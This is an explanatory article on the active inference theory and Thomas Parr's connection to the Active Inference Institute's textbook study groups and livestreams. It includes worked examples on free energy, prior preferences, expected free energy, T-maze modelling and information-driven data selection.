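# Thomas Parr's talks and textbook sessions with the Active Inference Institute

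## The book, the study groups and the record of Parr's sessions

Active inference is a theory that organisms perceive, plan and act by inference. In this theory, an organism has a probabilistic model of what causes its sensations, and uses it to work out what is happening around it and to choose what to do next. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory alongside a more general claim, the free energy principle, which is that any system that persists apart from its surroundings can be described as minimising free energy, a precisely defined statistical quantity.

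According to Carleton University's notice for a talk he gave there, *Generative World Models and Behaviour* (2026), Thomas Parr is a practising physician and theoretical neurobiologist who took his medical degree and PhD at University College London, where he worked with Friston. IAI's author page, *Thomas Parr*, lists him as an Academic Clinical Fellow in Neurology at Oxford. He is also first author of the textbook from which many newcomers learn the theory. The Active Inference Institute, an online non-profit, has run study groups on the book since 2022.

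### The 2022 textbook

In *Active Inference* (2022), Parr, Pezzulo and Friston set out to give the first comprehensive treatment of the theory, and they derive all of it from a single imperative to minimise free energy. In the first half of the book, they introduce the theory conceptually and formally and place it among other theories of cognition. In the second half, they build specific computational models to explain perception, attention, memory and planning.

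Chapters in the theory half of the book, such as chapter 2, "The Low Road to Active Inference", develop an argument, in this case from the idea that perception is a form of Bayesian inference towards free energy. Chapters in the modelling half, such as chapter 7, "Active Inference in Discrete Time", are more practical, and the reader has to specify the states, observations and actions for a task and then see what behaviour follows. The chapters can be read out of order. A philosophy reading group in Barcelona read chapter 2 at the University of Barcelona's *Active Inference (II)* (2023) and skipped to chapter 7 two weeks later, at the university's *Active Inference (III)* (2023), to work through some simple models.

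### Models, policies and free energy

Both halves depend on a small vocabulary, which a toy example can introduce. Suppose someone works in a windowless office and wonders whether it is raining. The weather is a hidden state because she cannot see it, but she can see whether a colleague comes in carrying an umbrella.

Her *generative model* is her probabilistic model of how hidden states produce observations. Here it consists of how likely she thinks rain is before she sees anything (say 50%) and how likely she thinks an umbrella is in each kind of weather (say 80% if it is raining and 20% if it is dry). Generative models are older than active inference. *Five Fristonian Formulae* (Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of Friston's work through five equations, beginning with the use of simple generative models in statistics.

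The *generative process* is what produces the observations, in this example the real weather and the real colleague. The model may not match it. If the colleague carries an umbrella every day out of habit, the umbrella is not evidence about the weather, but the office worker will still update her beliefs as though it were.

A *policy* is a sequence of actions the agent could take, such as walking to the lobby, looking outside and going back for a coat. Agents in this theory choose among policies by scoring each one on its expected free energy, which is calculated over observations they might make in the future.

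*Variational free energy* concerns the observation already in hand. For hidden states s, an observation o and the agent's current beliefs Q(s), the formula is

F = KL[Q(s) || P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

The last term, −ln P(o), is the *surprise* of the observation, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's beliefs are from P(s|o), the probability distribution that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprise.

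The colleague walks in with an umbrella. The model gives this a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain is now 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the office worker ignores the umbrella and stays at 50:50, the divergence is 0.223 and F is 0.916. If she moves to 80:20, the divergence is zero and F falls to 0.693. If she is overconfident and moves to 95:5, F rises again, to about 0.787.

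This formula contains the Bayesian answer that the agent is trying to find, but it can be rearranged to avoid that. F also equals the average, under the agent's beliefs, of ln Q(s) − ln P(o,s), and P(o,s) comes directly from the generative model. In the example, the two joint probabilities are 0.4 (umbrella and rain) and 0.1 (umbrella and no rain), and beliefs of 50:50 again give 0.916. An agent can therefore lower F step by step without computing the exact answer. This saves no work with two states, but it helps when there are so many states that the sum needed for P(o) is too large to carry out.

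Changing her beliefs can take the office worker down to 0.693 and no further. To get below the surprise of an observation, an agent has to obtain a different observation, and in this theory that is a job for action. (In the toy case it would not help, since an empty-handed colleague is exactly as probable as one with an umbrella.)

### How the study groups work

According to its own history (Active Inference Institute, 2024), the Institute began as a small online group in 2020, operated as the Active Inference Lab from 2021 and became a Delaware non-profit in mid-2022. Volunteers do all the work. The study group was formed, according to the history, because few universities or other institutions offered learners any support with the textbook. *The Active Inference Institute and Active Inference Ecosystem* (Aguirre, Boik and colleagues, 2023) also warns that scholars in the field who come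 from different disciplines may read the same term differently and pass on the resulting errors without noticing.

Each numbered intake of the group is called a cohort. Its members read the chapters in order, with a break after chapter 5. They write questions about each chapter in a shared online workspace, and facilitators help them work out answers and connect them with other learners. By mid-2024 the workspace held "hundreds of questions", according to the Institute's *Quarterly Roundtable #2 in 2024* (2024). The Institute also records meetings. The listings of two unrelated livestreams, *Active Inference Goes to School* and *Working with Gerald Edelman*, link to full playlists for cohorts 4 and 5.

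The first cohort started in May 2022 and finished the book by December. By then about 50 people had been active to some degree, and the Institute was inviting members of the first cohort to return as learning assistants, according to its *Quarterly Roundtable #4 in 2022* (2022). Cohort 2 was due to start the second half of the book in January 2023, as cohort 3 started the first. The Institute's *April 2023 Newsletter* announced cohort 4 for that May. Cohort 5 followed, cohort 6 was under way by June 2024, and the Institute scheduled cohort 7 to begin on 15 July. Cohort 8, which appears to be the latest numbered cohort to study the 2022 book, had begun by the time of the *February 2025 Newsletter*, while cohort 7 was still running.

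In 2026 the Institute took up a second textbook, *Fundamentals of Active Inference* by Sanjeev Namjoshi, which is written for engineers. Members had already worked through a draft with Namjoshi between early 2023 and mid-2024. The Institute announced in its *February 2026 Newsletter* that a study group on the finished book would start in April. By the time of the *June 2026 Newsletter*, the group was meeting weekly and publishing its recordings.

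### The sessions tied to Parr

The evidence connecting Parr with particular sessions comes from his website and the Institute's livestreams on papers. His website lists an Institute "book discussion" among his talks and interviews, and two of the livestreams were about papers he co-wrote. Livestream 045 was about a restatement of the free energy principle, and its archive entry is the Institute's *Transcript of discussion on* "The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple" (2022). Livestream 057 was about choosing which data to collect, and its last part is the Institute's *Active Inference LiveStream 057.2 ~ Active Data Selection and Information Seeking*.

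| Session | Date | Format | Speakers named in the listing | Parr's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book discussion | Not given | "Discussion" | None | Probably spoke; no confirmation |
| Livestream 045.0 | 27 May 2022 | Discussion "with authors" | None | Unknown |
| Livestream 045.1 | 1 June 2022 | Discussion "with authors" | None | Unknown |
| Livestream 045.2 | 8 June 2022 | Discussion "with authors" | None | Unknown |
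| Livestream 057.0 | 2024, day not given | Background video | None | Unknown |
| Livestreams 057.1 and 057.2 | 2024, days not given | Participatory group discussions | None | Unknown |
| Textbook cohorts 1 to 8 | From May 2022 | Study-group meetings | None | Book discussed; no sign that he attended |

The book discussion is the session at which Parr is most likely to have spoken. The other entries on his page are his own interviews and academic talks, and it would be odd for him to list an event he had missed. But he gives no date, so the page doesn't show whether this was a cohort meeting or a separate event.

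The Institute's transcript entry for livestream 045 gives no reason to think Parr took part. It uses the phrase "with authors", but the paper has seven authors (Friston, Lancelot Da Costa, Noor Sajid, Conor Heins, Kai Ueltzhöffer, Grigorios Pavliotis and Parr), and any two of them would justify the plural. The entry for livestream 048 (2022), held three months later, describes a discussion "with an author" and lists a university in Montreal as an affiliation beside the Institute. A library catalogue credits that transcript to Tison, Tickles and colleagues (2022), and Rémi Tison is one of the paper's two authors. The entry for 045 lists only the Institute, which may be a sign that Parr was absent, or the cataloguing may have been less careful in June than in September.

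Someone could settle this question in an afternoon, since recordings of all three parts of 045 are on YouTube and the transcript is public. The Institute's transcripts can include a list of speakers for each session. The one for *ActInf Livestream #036* (2022) lists Daniel Friedman and Bleu Knight, both of the Institute, for an opening part that introduced the paper's ideas. If 045 followed the same pattern, a visiting author would be more likely to appear in the second or third part than in the first.

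The descriptions of livestream 057 weakly suggest that a group read the paper without its authors. The Institute calls the last two parts "participatory group discussion" and, unlike with 045, does not mention authors. Parr may still have joined one of them.

No appearance by Parr has been found so far in the other places checked. *1st Applied Active Inference Symposium* (Friston, Douglass and colleagues, 2021) lists nine participants, and Parr is not one of them. Zohreh Rahmannejad's announcement of the *5th Applied Active Inference Symposium* (2025), for which the Institute's *September 2025 Newsletter* advertised Friston as keynote speaker and more than 20 presenters, does not mention Parr either. The Institute's list of livestreams for the last quarter of 2022 has no session with Parr. The weekly meetings of Friston's research group, which are among the Institute's projects, remain a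 possible lead. The Institute's *November 2025 Newsletter* points to recordings of them on YouTube but does not identify the speakers. Given Parr's history with Friston, he could well be in some of the recordings.

Parr's formal ties to the Institute are also looser than Friston's. Friston is a legal founding member and sat on the scientific advisory board in 2023 and 2024, while Parr is not listed on the board for either year. But Parr has written with people who run the Institute. Its Telegram channel announced a 2023 paper on evolution and development by seven authors, including Parr, Friedman and Knight.

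Parr is not listed as a speaker for any of these sessions, and no remark made at the Institute can safely be attributed to him until someone has matched it to a recording or a speaker list. The same caution applies to the written answers in the cohorts' workspace, which come from facilitators and learners. His views are much easier to check in the open-access textbook, in his published papers, and in *Dr. Thomas Parr* (2024), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in which he discussed the book for over two and a half hours.

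## How preferences enter a model as expectations

Active inference does not represent desires separately from expectations. An agent has a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over outcomes (the observations it might make) that gives higher probability to the outcomes it seeks. Formally, wanting dinner is a kind of expecting dinner. Newcomers often find this confusing because people regularly want things they don't expect and expect many things they dread.

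With no transcript of the Institute's book discussion to go on, the answer here comes from Parr's book and papers.

In the book, Parr and colleagues use "surprise" to mean how far an agent's observations are from the ones it prefers, which are those that keep it intact. For a fish, that means being in water. A fish on the deck of a boat is in a surprising state in this sense, even if it can predict the next few seconds well.

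Parr and Friston (2019) suggest in *Generalised free energy and active inference* that nobody would shop for ingredients without believing that they would end up eating dinner. The belief may be false, but people act to make it true. This argument is persuasive for dinner but less so for lottery tickets, which people buy while fully expecting to lose. To explain those purchases, the theory has to distinguish what an agent prefers from what it predicts.

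### Preferences, forecasts, rewards and utilities

Suppose a hungry vole in a bare field gives itself a 5% chance of finding food if it stays and a 60% chance if it crosses to the hedge. These forecasts come from its generative model, depend on the policy, and change with the evidence. Its prior preference gives food a probability of 90%, and that figure stays the same when the field turns out to be empty. The vole is not mistaken about the field, because its preference and its forecast are separate distributions over the same outcomes. It looks for a policy that brings the forecast closer to the preference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 1.99 if it stays and 0.31 if it crosses, so it crosses to the hedge.

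Some of the confusion comes from notation. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that researchers have often written both distributions as P(o), although the preferences usually stay constant while the model's predictions change with each observation. Champion and colleagues call the preferences the target and the predictions the forecast. Another common solution is to write the preferences as P(o|C), where C stands for whatever the agent prefers.

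Parr and Friston compare two versions of the theory, which differ in how literally the vole expects food. In the usual one, preferences affect only the agent's prior beliefs about its policies, so the vole expects to do whatever tends to lead to food. They defend this with a *reductio ad absurdum*. Suppose a creature minimises free energy and acts on its beliefs about what it will do. If it didn't believe that it would choose policies with low expected free energy, it would infer and carry out other policies, and so would not minimise free energy. The argument assumes that the creature minimises free energy, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that animals do.

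In the other version, preferences are part of the generative model itself, and the agent treats observations it has not yet made as hidden states. The vole's beliefs about its future are biased towards food, which Parr and Friston connect to research on human optimism. This bias carries a penalty that favours policies that lead to food naturally, given what the vole knows about fields and hedges, so it can't just sit still and expect food to appear. Both versions lead to the same form of beliefs about policies, so behaviour alone may not show which is right.

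Preferences also differ from rewards and utilities. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, a reward is a number that the agent receives from its environment. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The logarithm of a prior preference, ln P(o|C), plays much the same role, a comparison Parr and Friston make themselves. But probabilities have to sum to one, so an agent can't prefer one outcome more without preferring others less. Multiplying the log preferences by ten (and rescaling so that the probabilities still sum to one) also makes an agent much less willing to give up food for information, whereas multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility.

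### Expected free energy in two forms

That trade-off is built into *expected free energy*, the score by which an agent compares policies. For a policy π, it is

G(π) = −(information gain) − E[ln P(o|C)]

*Information gain* is the expected change in beliefs from an observation. The agent calculates it by working out how far each possible observation under the policy would move its beliefs about the hidden states (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), then averaging the results. The last term is the average surprise of the predicted outcomes, given the preferences.

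A lower expected free energy, G, is better. MIT Press' *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* fixes an error about this in the textbook's first printing, changing "maximisation of expected free energy" to "minimisation" in Box 3.3 on page 61. Maximising G would select the worst available policy. The mistake is easy to make because the agent does seek high information gain and high log preference, but both terms enter G with a minus sign.

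The same score has a second form, which van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, set beside the first:

G(π) = ambiguity + risk

*Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the hidden state, averaged over the states it expects. *Risk* is the divergence between the outcomes it predicts and those it prefers, KL[Q(o|π) || P(o|C)].

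Only one step is needed to get from one form to the other. Information gain equals the total uncertainty about the coming observation, H[Q(o|π)], minus the ambiguity. Substituting this into the first formula gives

G(π) = ambiguity − H[Q(o|π)] − E[ln P(o|C)]

and the last two terms together are the risk.

Risk is zero when the forecast matches the preference exactly, so a vole that prefers food at 90% has less risk with a feeder that works 90% of the time than with one that always works. Adding ambiguity usually reverses this ranking. If the failures are pure chance, G is 0.325 for the unreliable feeder and 0.105 for the reliable one, so the vole chooses the reliable one. If each failure would reveal something about a hidden state, G for the unreliable feeder can fall to zero, in which case the vole chooses it.

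### The cue and the feeder

The following invented example is not from Parr or the textbook. An animal thinks a store of seeds is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It can look at a cue that shows which side the store is on, or go to a feeder that gives food at random half the time and provides no information about the store. The four possible outcomes are food, no food, a cue pointing left and a cue pointing right.

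The cue settles a 50:50 question, so its information gain is ln 2, or 0.693, while the feeder's is zero. Suppose the animal's preferences are 0.7 for food and 0.1 for each of the other outcomes. Either cue then has a surprise of −ln 0.1 = 2.303, so G for looking at the cue is 2.303 − 0.693 = 1.61. G for the feeder is the average of −ln 0.7 and −ln 0.1, which is 1.33. This is lower, so the animal feeds. If its preferences are instead 0.4 for food and 0.2 for each of the others, G is 0.92 for looking at the cue and 1.26 for the feeder, so it looks first.

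| Preference for food / each other outcome | Option | Information gain | Average surprise against preferences | Ambiguity | Risk | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.1 | Cue | 0.693 | 2.303 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.61 |
| 0.7 / 0.1 | Feeder | 0 | 1.330 | 0.693 | 0.637 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 / 0.2 | Cue | 0.693 | 1.609 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 / 0.2 | Feeder | 0 | 1.263 | 0.693 | 0.570 | 1.26 |

The animal has the same beliefs about the cue, the feeder and the store in both cases, and only its preferences differ. It feeds when its preferences make food more than four times as probable as each of the other outcomes (the threshold is about 0.57 against 0.14), and looks when the ratio is lower.

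These choices are certain only if the animal always takes the option with the lowest G. Van Oostrum and colleagues describe an agent that instead picks policies at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−G). That agent would feed about 57% of the time with the first set of preferences and look first about 59% of the time with the second.

Information gain matters even more when policies have several steps. Van Oostrum and colleagues work through the T-maze, a standard test in which one arm of a maze probably holds a reward and a cue elsewhere shows which arm it is. They weight reward, no reward and loss at 3, 2 and 1. When the agent scores the policy "go to the cue, then the left arm" at the start, it still puts the odds of the reward being on the left at 50:50, because the policy ends in the left arm whatever the cue shows. The better choice the agent could make after reading the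 cue therefore raises the policy's score only through the information gain, not through the preference term.

### Four formulas, one definition

The preferences described so far are over outcomes, such as seeing food. Preferences can also be over hidden states, such as being where the food is, and researchers use formulas of both kinds. In the revised version of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion and colleagues collect four formulas from the literature and ask whether they all follow from one definition. The two given above are equal. The other two, one of which uses risk over states instead of risk over outcomes, are equal to each other and never lower than the first two.

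To get from the first pair to the second, Champion and colleagues must assume that observations depend on states in the agent's target exactly as they do in its generative model. This restricts what the agent can prefer. Suppose there are two states and a sensor that identifies either of them correctly 60% of the time, and the agent wants the first reading with a probability of 0.8. The matching preferences over states would be 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. The agent would get the first reading 60% of the time if it were certain to be in the first state and 40% of the time if it were certain to be in the second, so its preference for that reading has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent is free to prefer any mix of readings only if each state always produces its own distinct reading.

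Starting from risk over states avoids this problem, and the textbook's appendix has a justification for that definition, but then only two of the four formulas follow. Starting from risk over outcomes gives all four, subject to the restriction, but nobody has yet rigorously justified that definition.

Champion and colleagues answer much of the objection themselves. Working programs exist with preferences of either kind, and they plan coherently. Problems arise when a model needs both kinds at once, or when someone swaps one formula for another and expects the same behaviour. The cue-and-feeder example avoids these problems because its two forms are equal whatever the animal prefers. Friston and others also replied in 2023 that all the formulas agree when there is almost no noise between states and observations. But an agent has little use for the ambiguity term when there is so little noise,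 and Champion and colleagues note that the noisy case remains open. The objection seems to weaken the claim that everything follows from a single imperative more than it weakens the models people build.

### Hard goals, soft goals and untried routes

The formula doesn't set the numbers in P(o|C), so somebody has to choose them. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much this choice matters. Their simulated agents started in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn where each move led. They chose among 256 four-move policies, only six of which reached the goal.

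Torresan and colleagues gave their agents preferences over states and varied these preferences in two ways. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it out according to distance from that square. Some agents also had a separate preference for each time step, which marked out a route through intermediate squares. The researchers call this goal shaping. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes of five steps.

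With hard goals and shaping, every agent reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and shaping, the agents took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after that. Without shaping, success dropped sharply at around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% of agents in most episodes. Soft goals did slightly better than hard ones without shaping, at 15% against 14.2%. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, and an agent could spend at most one in five steps at the goal. With only ten agents in each group, such a small gap is weak evidence that soft goals work better.

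The shaping that helped agents succeed also led them to learn less about the grid. They settled on one route, while the unshaped agents eventually found all six and might cope better if something blocked the usual one.

Unshaped agents also came to rate some failing policies above successful ones. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the goal square and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A policy that the agent knows will succeed still passes through three wrong squares on the way, each with a risk of 4.61, so its total risk is about 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an untried policy leads, its forecast is flat and the risk is 1.91 per step, or only 7.6 over four steps, so the agent's ignorance makes that policy look safer. Shaping removes the problem by making the preferred square at each step the one on the successful route.

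Torresan and colleagues point out that this is also useful, because it leads agents to try unfamiliar routes. Two other parts of the scheme limit the harm. Variational free energy counts against policies with very uncertain consequences, and the agents chose each move by adding up the support for it across all policies, so one overrated policy rarely determined the choice.

They also reply, more broadly, that reinforcement learning has the same problem, because its designers have to choose a reward function. Soft goals and goal shaping have close counterparts there. That seems fair, but it also weakens the claim that active inference does without reward. A modeller who gets good behaviour by drawing a route of preferred squares by hand has already supplied much of the solution. The experiment was very small, though, and used moves with fully predictable results, so the size of these effects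 elsewhere is unknown.

### Where preferences come from

The fish's preference for water presumably comes from evolution, since fish that did not seek water left few descendants. Parr and Friston start from a similar idea, that living things persist by staying within a small range of their possible states. But Parr and colleagues also list friends and jobs among the things that more complex organisms seek, and natural selection can't have specified a job. They allow for adaptive strategies that develop through culture and individual learning as well as over evolutionary time.

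How an animal could learn its preferences is harder to explain. If it learned them only by counting what it observes, a vole that had gone hungry for a month would come to prefer hunger. Something has to mark certain outcomes as preferable before the counting starts, and inherited bodily needs are the obvious candidate. Researchers have built agents that learn their preferences, but Torresan and colleagues treat these as exceptions. Champion and colleagues also question whether preferences learned over outcomes are compatible with the agent's model of how states produce observations.

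In most published simulations, the modeller supplies the preferences. Van Oostrum and colleagues assume that the agent has them, and Torresan and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. This is reasonable in a simulation, but it limits what we can infer from a good fit to behaviour. In the cue-and-feeder example, an observer who sees the animal go to the feeder could conclude that it strongly prefers food, or that its preference is weaker but it already knows where the seeds are. To tell these apart, the observer needs evidence about what the animal believes as well as what it does.

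## How to build a model and choose data for it

A modeller has to specify more than preferences before simulating an animal's behaviour. In Chapter 6 of the textbook, Parr and colleagues also have the modeller decide which system to model, what form its generative model takes, what goes into that model, and how the world outside the system actually works. Standard software then derives the behaviour by minimising free energy.

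The advice in this section comes from the book, because no modelling tip given at the Institute or written in the cohorts' shared notes can be traced to Parr.

### The boundary and the form

In this example, a rat starts at the centre of a T-maze. One arm holds food, the other gives a shock, and the cue is at the foot of the T. The active inference Python library pymdp includes a similar maze, but the numbers below are invented.

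The modeller first chooses a boundary between the system and its surroundings, called a *Markov blanket*. Given the states of the blanket, the inside and outside are statistically independent. The blanket has sensory states, through which the world affects the system, and active states, through which the system affects the world. If the blanket is drawn around the rat's nervous system, the rest of its body is part of the outside world, and the rat has to infer its own hunger from internal signals. If it is drawn around a single neuron, the outside world includes the rest of the brain. The choice of boundary therefore determines what is making the inferences and what they are about. Here the boundary goes around the nervous system, and the model leaves out hunger by assuming that it stays constant.

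The modeller next chooses between discrete and continuous variables. Separate places and moves suit discrete variables and discrete time steps, while muscle length or running speed would suit continuous ones. This choice can commit the modeller to a hypothesis about neurons. Continuous models lead to predictive coding, in which higher brain areas send down predictions and lower ones send back errors, but discrete models need a different kind of message. Someone who picks discrete time for convenience has no reason to take those messages as a finding about the brain. A model can also combine the two forms, with discrete decisions directing continuous movements.

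A model can have one timescale or several. Parr and colleagues give the example of language, where a word outlasts its phonemes and a sentence outlasts its words, so each needs its own level. The rat needs only one level for a single run. If the experimenter switched the food to the other arm every few days, a slower level could track those switches.

The rat's model also needs temporal depth, which means it must predict where each action would lead, because expected free energy depends on observations the rat hasn't made yet. The modeller chooses how many moves ahead the rat looks. Some planners also consider what the rat would do after each possible observation. According to pymdp's documentation, this takes more computation but better captures how uncertainty will change.

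### Writing out the maze

The rat's hidden states are its location (centre, cue, left arm or right arm) and the side the food is on. It makes three observations at each step: where it is, what it gets (nothing, food or a shock), and what the cue shows (nothing, left or right). It has four actions, one for going to each location, including the one it is in. The rest of the model is four sets of arrays.

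| Array | What it specifies | Values in this maze | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | Probability of each observation in each state | Location always visible; food or shock certain in the arms; cue correct 90% of the time | 4×4×2 for location, 3×4×2 for outcome, 3×4×2 for cue |
| B, transitions | Probability of the next state, given the current state and the action | Every move succeeds; the food stays where it is | 4×4×4 for location, 2×2×1 for food |
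| C, preferences | Preferred probability of each observation | Food 0.7, nothing 0.28, shock 0.02; no preference among places or cue readings | 4, 3 and 3 |
| D, initial beliefs | Beliefs before the first move | Certainly at the centre; food equally likely on either side | 4 and 2 |

In pymdp, A and C have an entry for each kind of observation, and B and D have one for each kind of hidden state. The library's own maze has a fifth location, between the two arms, so its movement array is 5×5×5. The book also describes an optional E array for habits, which favour some policies regardless of their expected free energy.

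Keeping location and food separate makes the model much smaller. A single list of all eight combinations would need 256 transition probabilities, while the two B arrays contain 68. The saving depends on the rat's movements not affecting where the food is, which is true here.

The rat can now score its possible first moves. Looking at the cue has an information gain of 0.368, and the surprise of getting nothing is −ln 0.28, or 1.273, so G is 0.90. Staying at the centre provides no information, so G is 1.27. Entering an arm would reveal for certain where the food is, a gain of 0.693, but the risk of a shock raises the average surprise to 2.134 and G to 1.44. The rat therefore looks at the cue, which has the lowest G. If the cue points left, G for the left arm is 0.39 and the rat goes there. Planning two moves ahead leads to the same first move, with a G of 1.29 for looking first and 1.80 for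 trying an arm and then going wherever the food turns out to be.

Choosing the variables was easy because the maze is artificial. In general, Parr and colleagues advise making the generative model as similar as possible to how the data are thought to arise. In psychology, this often means imagining how the experimenter produces the stimuli. If several models seem plausible, the modeller compares their free energy.

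The modeller also decides what the rat can learn. The rat's beliefs about where the food is change within a run, while its beliefs about how reliable the cue is would change slowly, over many runs. A rat that is learning the cue's reliability has another reason to visit the cue. Neural networks could replace the handwritten arrays for larger tasks, but Parr and colleagues warn that parts trained independently no longer share a single objective. The modeller would then have to choose the network's layers and learning rate instead of the variables.

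### When the world differs from the model

The generative process comes last in the recipe, which Parr and colleagues admit may seem bizarre, since a modeller usually starts with a task in mind. They leave it until last because in many of their examples it is nearly the same as the generative model. Even if the numbers are identical, A describes the maze itself in the process and the rat's beliefs about the maze in the model. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) makes a similar distinction for behaviour by defining the process over actions and the model over "control states", which the agent has to infer.

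A small mismatch can have large effects. Suppose the experimenter sets the cue once per run, it points left, and the rat looks twice. In this kind of model an observation depends only on the current state, so the rat treats the second look as new evidence and becomes 98.8% confident that the food is on the left, when it should still be 90% confident. The modeller would fix this by adding a hidden state for what the cue is set to show. A cue that is right only half the time would be uninformative, like the office colleague's habitual umbrella, but a rat with a fixed A array would go on trusting it and get a shock on half its runs.

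Other mismatches do no harm. A rodent could escape from some mazes without a map, using a model that only relates whisker movements to touch. It would go forward until it expected to feel a wall, then turn. Parr and colleagues contrast such action-oriented models with explicit ones that mirror the environment. They add that the body can handle part of a task, as in walking machines that descend a slope with no motors or sensors. So success in a simulation where model and process match is weak evidence about animals, whose models are presumably much rougher.

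### Measurements worth making

The rat chooses its data when it visits the cue. Parr, Friston and Peter Zeidman apply the same idea to scientists in *Active Data Selection and Information Seeking* (2024), the paper discussed in livestream 057. The Active Inference Institute's listing includes the abstract but no record of the discussion.

While statisticians usually use data to estimate parameters or compare models, Parr, Friston and Zeidman ask which data to collect in the first place. They start from vision, where people examine only a small part of a scene at a time and choose where to look next based on what they have already seen. An experimenter could likewise choose the measurement with the highest expected information gain, update the model with the result, and choose again.

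The following example is not from their paper. Suppose y = wx + noise, where the unknown w has a prior variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and the experimenter chooses x. The first measurement has an information gain of 0.5 ln(1 + x²), which is 0.35 at x = 1 and 1.15 at x = 3. A larger x gives more information because it magnifies the effect of w but not the noise. Repeating the measurement at x = 3 adds only 0.32 because the first one has already cut the variance of w to 0.1.

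Now suppose the noise at x = 3 has a variance of 9. The first gain there drops to 0.35, the same as at x = 1. The first result at x = 3 is therefore no more informative than the one at x = 1, even though it is far harder to predict (its variance is 18, compared with 2).

Parr, Friston and Zeidman make this point with a simulated curve that they estimate from noisy samples. They first choose 28 sampling points at random. The estimate is reasonably good, but some points almost coincide, which wastes effort. When they choose by information gain instead, the samples spread out and don't return to an earlier location until late in the run. They then add a preference of 0.25 for stopping, so another sample is worth taking only if it would add more than 0.25 to the information gained. The program makes the same first 15 choices and stops. With the same preference, the experimenter in the Gaussian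 example (with a noise variance of 1 throughout) would stop after two measurements at x = 3, because a third would add only 0.19.

A simpler rule is to sample wherever the result is most uncertain. Parr, Friston and Zeidman acknowledge that this would give the same results as choosing by information gain in several of their examples, but it fails when some places are noisier than others. In one simulation, the noise increases towards both ends of the curve, and the simpler rule would never stop because some uncertainty always remains that no sample can remove. Choosing by information gain starts in the less noisy middle, works outwards, and stops when the expected information no longer justifies another sample. Parr and his colleagues compare this to searching under a streetlight, where it is easiest to see.

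In the last of the simpler examples, the program samples a curve that changes over time, taking one measurement every eight time steps. It avoids places it has sampled recently but returns to them later, when its old measurements may be out of date.

### An adaptive clinical trial

In an adaptive trial, researchers change the design as results come in, as they did when testing treatments during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Parr, Friston and Zeidman propose using information gain to decide whom to enrol, how to divide participants between treatment and placebo, and when to stop the trial.

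Their simulation recruits eight participants at a time. For each group, the program chooses when to check who is still alive and whether to treat a third, a half or two thirds of the participants. The model estimates how survival depends on time, sex and treatment. The simulated treatment is harmful.

With random choices, the model had identified the pattern of survival after 16 groups. With choices based on information gain, the checks came later, since someone alive at a late check must also have been alive at every earlier one, but the estimates improved only slightly. About half the participants still received the harmful treatment, as might be expected from a design based only on information gain.

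A third version adds a preference for survival. A simple preference would lead the program to check patients on the day they enrol, when all of them are alive. To avoid this, Parr, Friston and Zeidman make the preference grow exponentially with time. The program then follows patients for longer and, as evidence of harm builds up, gradually assigns more of them to placebo.

The proposal seems sensible, but the simulations only demonstrate the method, and Parr, Friston and Zeidman did not systematically measure how much it helps. They suggest using large datasets to test whether models trained on actively chosen samples predict the remaining data better than models trained on other samples. The preferences are harder to settle, since someone has to decide how to weigh a death against the information the trial would provide. Parr and his colleagues suggest inferring the preferences from the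 stopping rules of earlier trials, or asking the people affected, as researchers have done to choose outcomes for cystic fibrosis trials.

### Fitting a model to behaviour

Chapter 9 of the textbook turns from simulated animals to real subjects. The researcher observes someone's choices and infers the generative model behind them. This requires two models, the subject's model of the task and the researcher's model of the subject. Friston and co-authors had earlier called this "meta-inference", or inference about somebody else's inferences.

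Suppose a real rat looks at the cue first in 40 of 100 runs, and that rats choose moves with probabilities proportional to e^(−G). A rat with the beliefs in the table would look first 35% of the time, and one that thought the cue was useless would look first 27% of the time. If the researcher considered both equally likely beforehand, the rat is now about 28 times more likely to trust the cue than to think it useless. A full analysis would estimate several quantities together, such as trust in the cue, dislike of shocks, and how strictly the rat follows its scores. In psychiatry, researchers can use such estimates to describe how patients differ.

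Hodson, Mehta and Smith object that this kind of success is weak evidence that the theory is true. In a review whose abstract appears in a listing of the Active Inference Institute's videos, they conclude that active inference models tend to explain behaviour reasonably well. But most studies used the models to describe differences between individuals or groups. Testing the theory would require formally comparing it with rivals, such as non-Bayesian models or model-free reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats actions that were rewarded without modelling why.

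In the maze, for example, a rat whose scores leave out the information-gain term still looks at the cue first 35% of the time, because the cue is at least a safe place to be. The 40 looks therefore barely distinguish a curious rat from an incurious one. The rats differ in how often they stay at the centre (24% for the curious rat and 35% for the other), so a researcher who recorded only visits to the cue would miss this difference.

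Another reason for caution, according to the book, is that any decision procedure is optimal under some set of prior beliefs (the complete class theorems). Parr and colleagues conclude that asking whether behaviour is optimal is meaningless, and that researchers should ask which priors would make it optimal and compare the candidates. That is reasonable for describing patients, but it is a weak defence of the theory because comparing priors never includes a model that works some other way.

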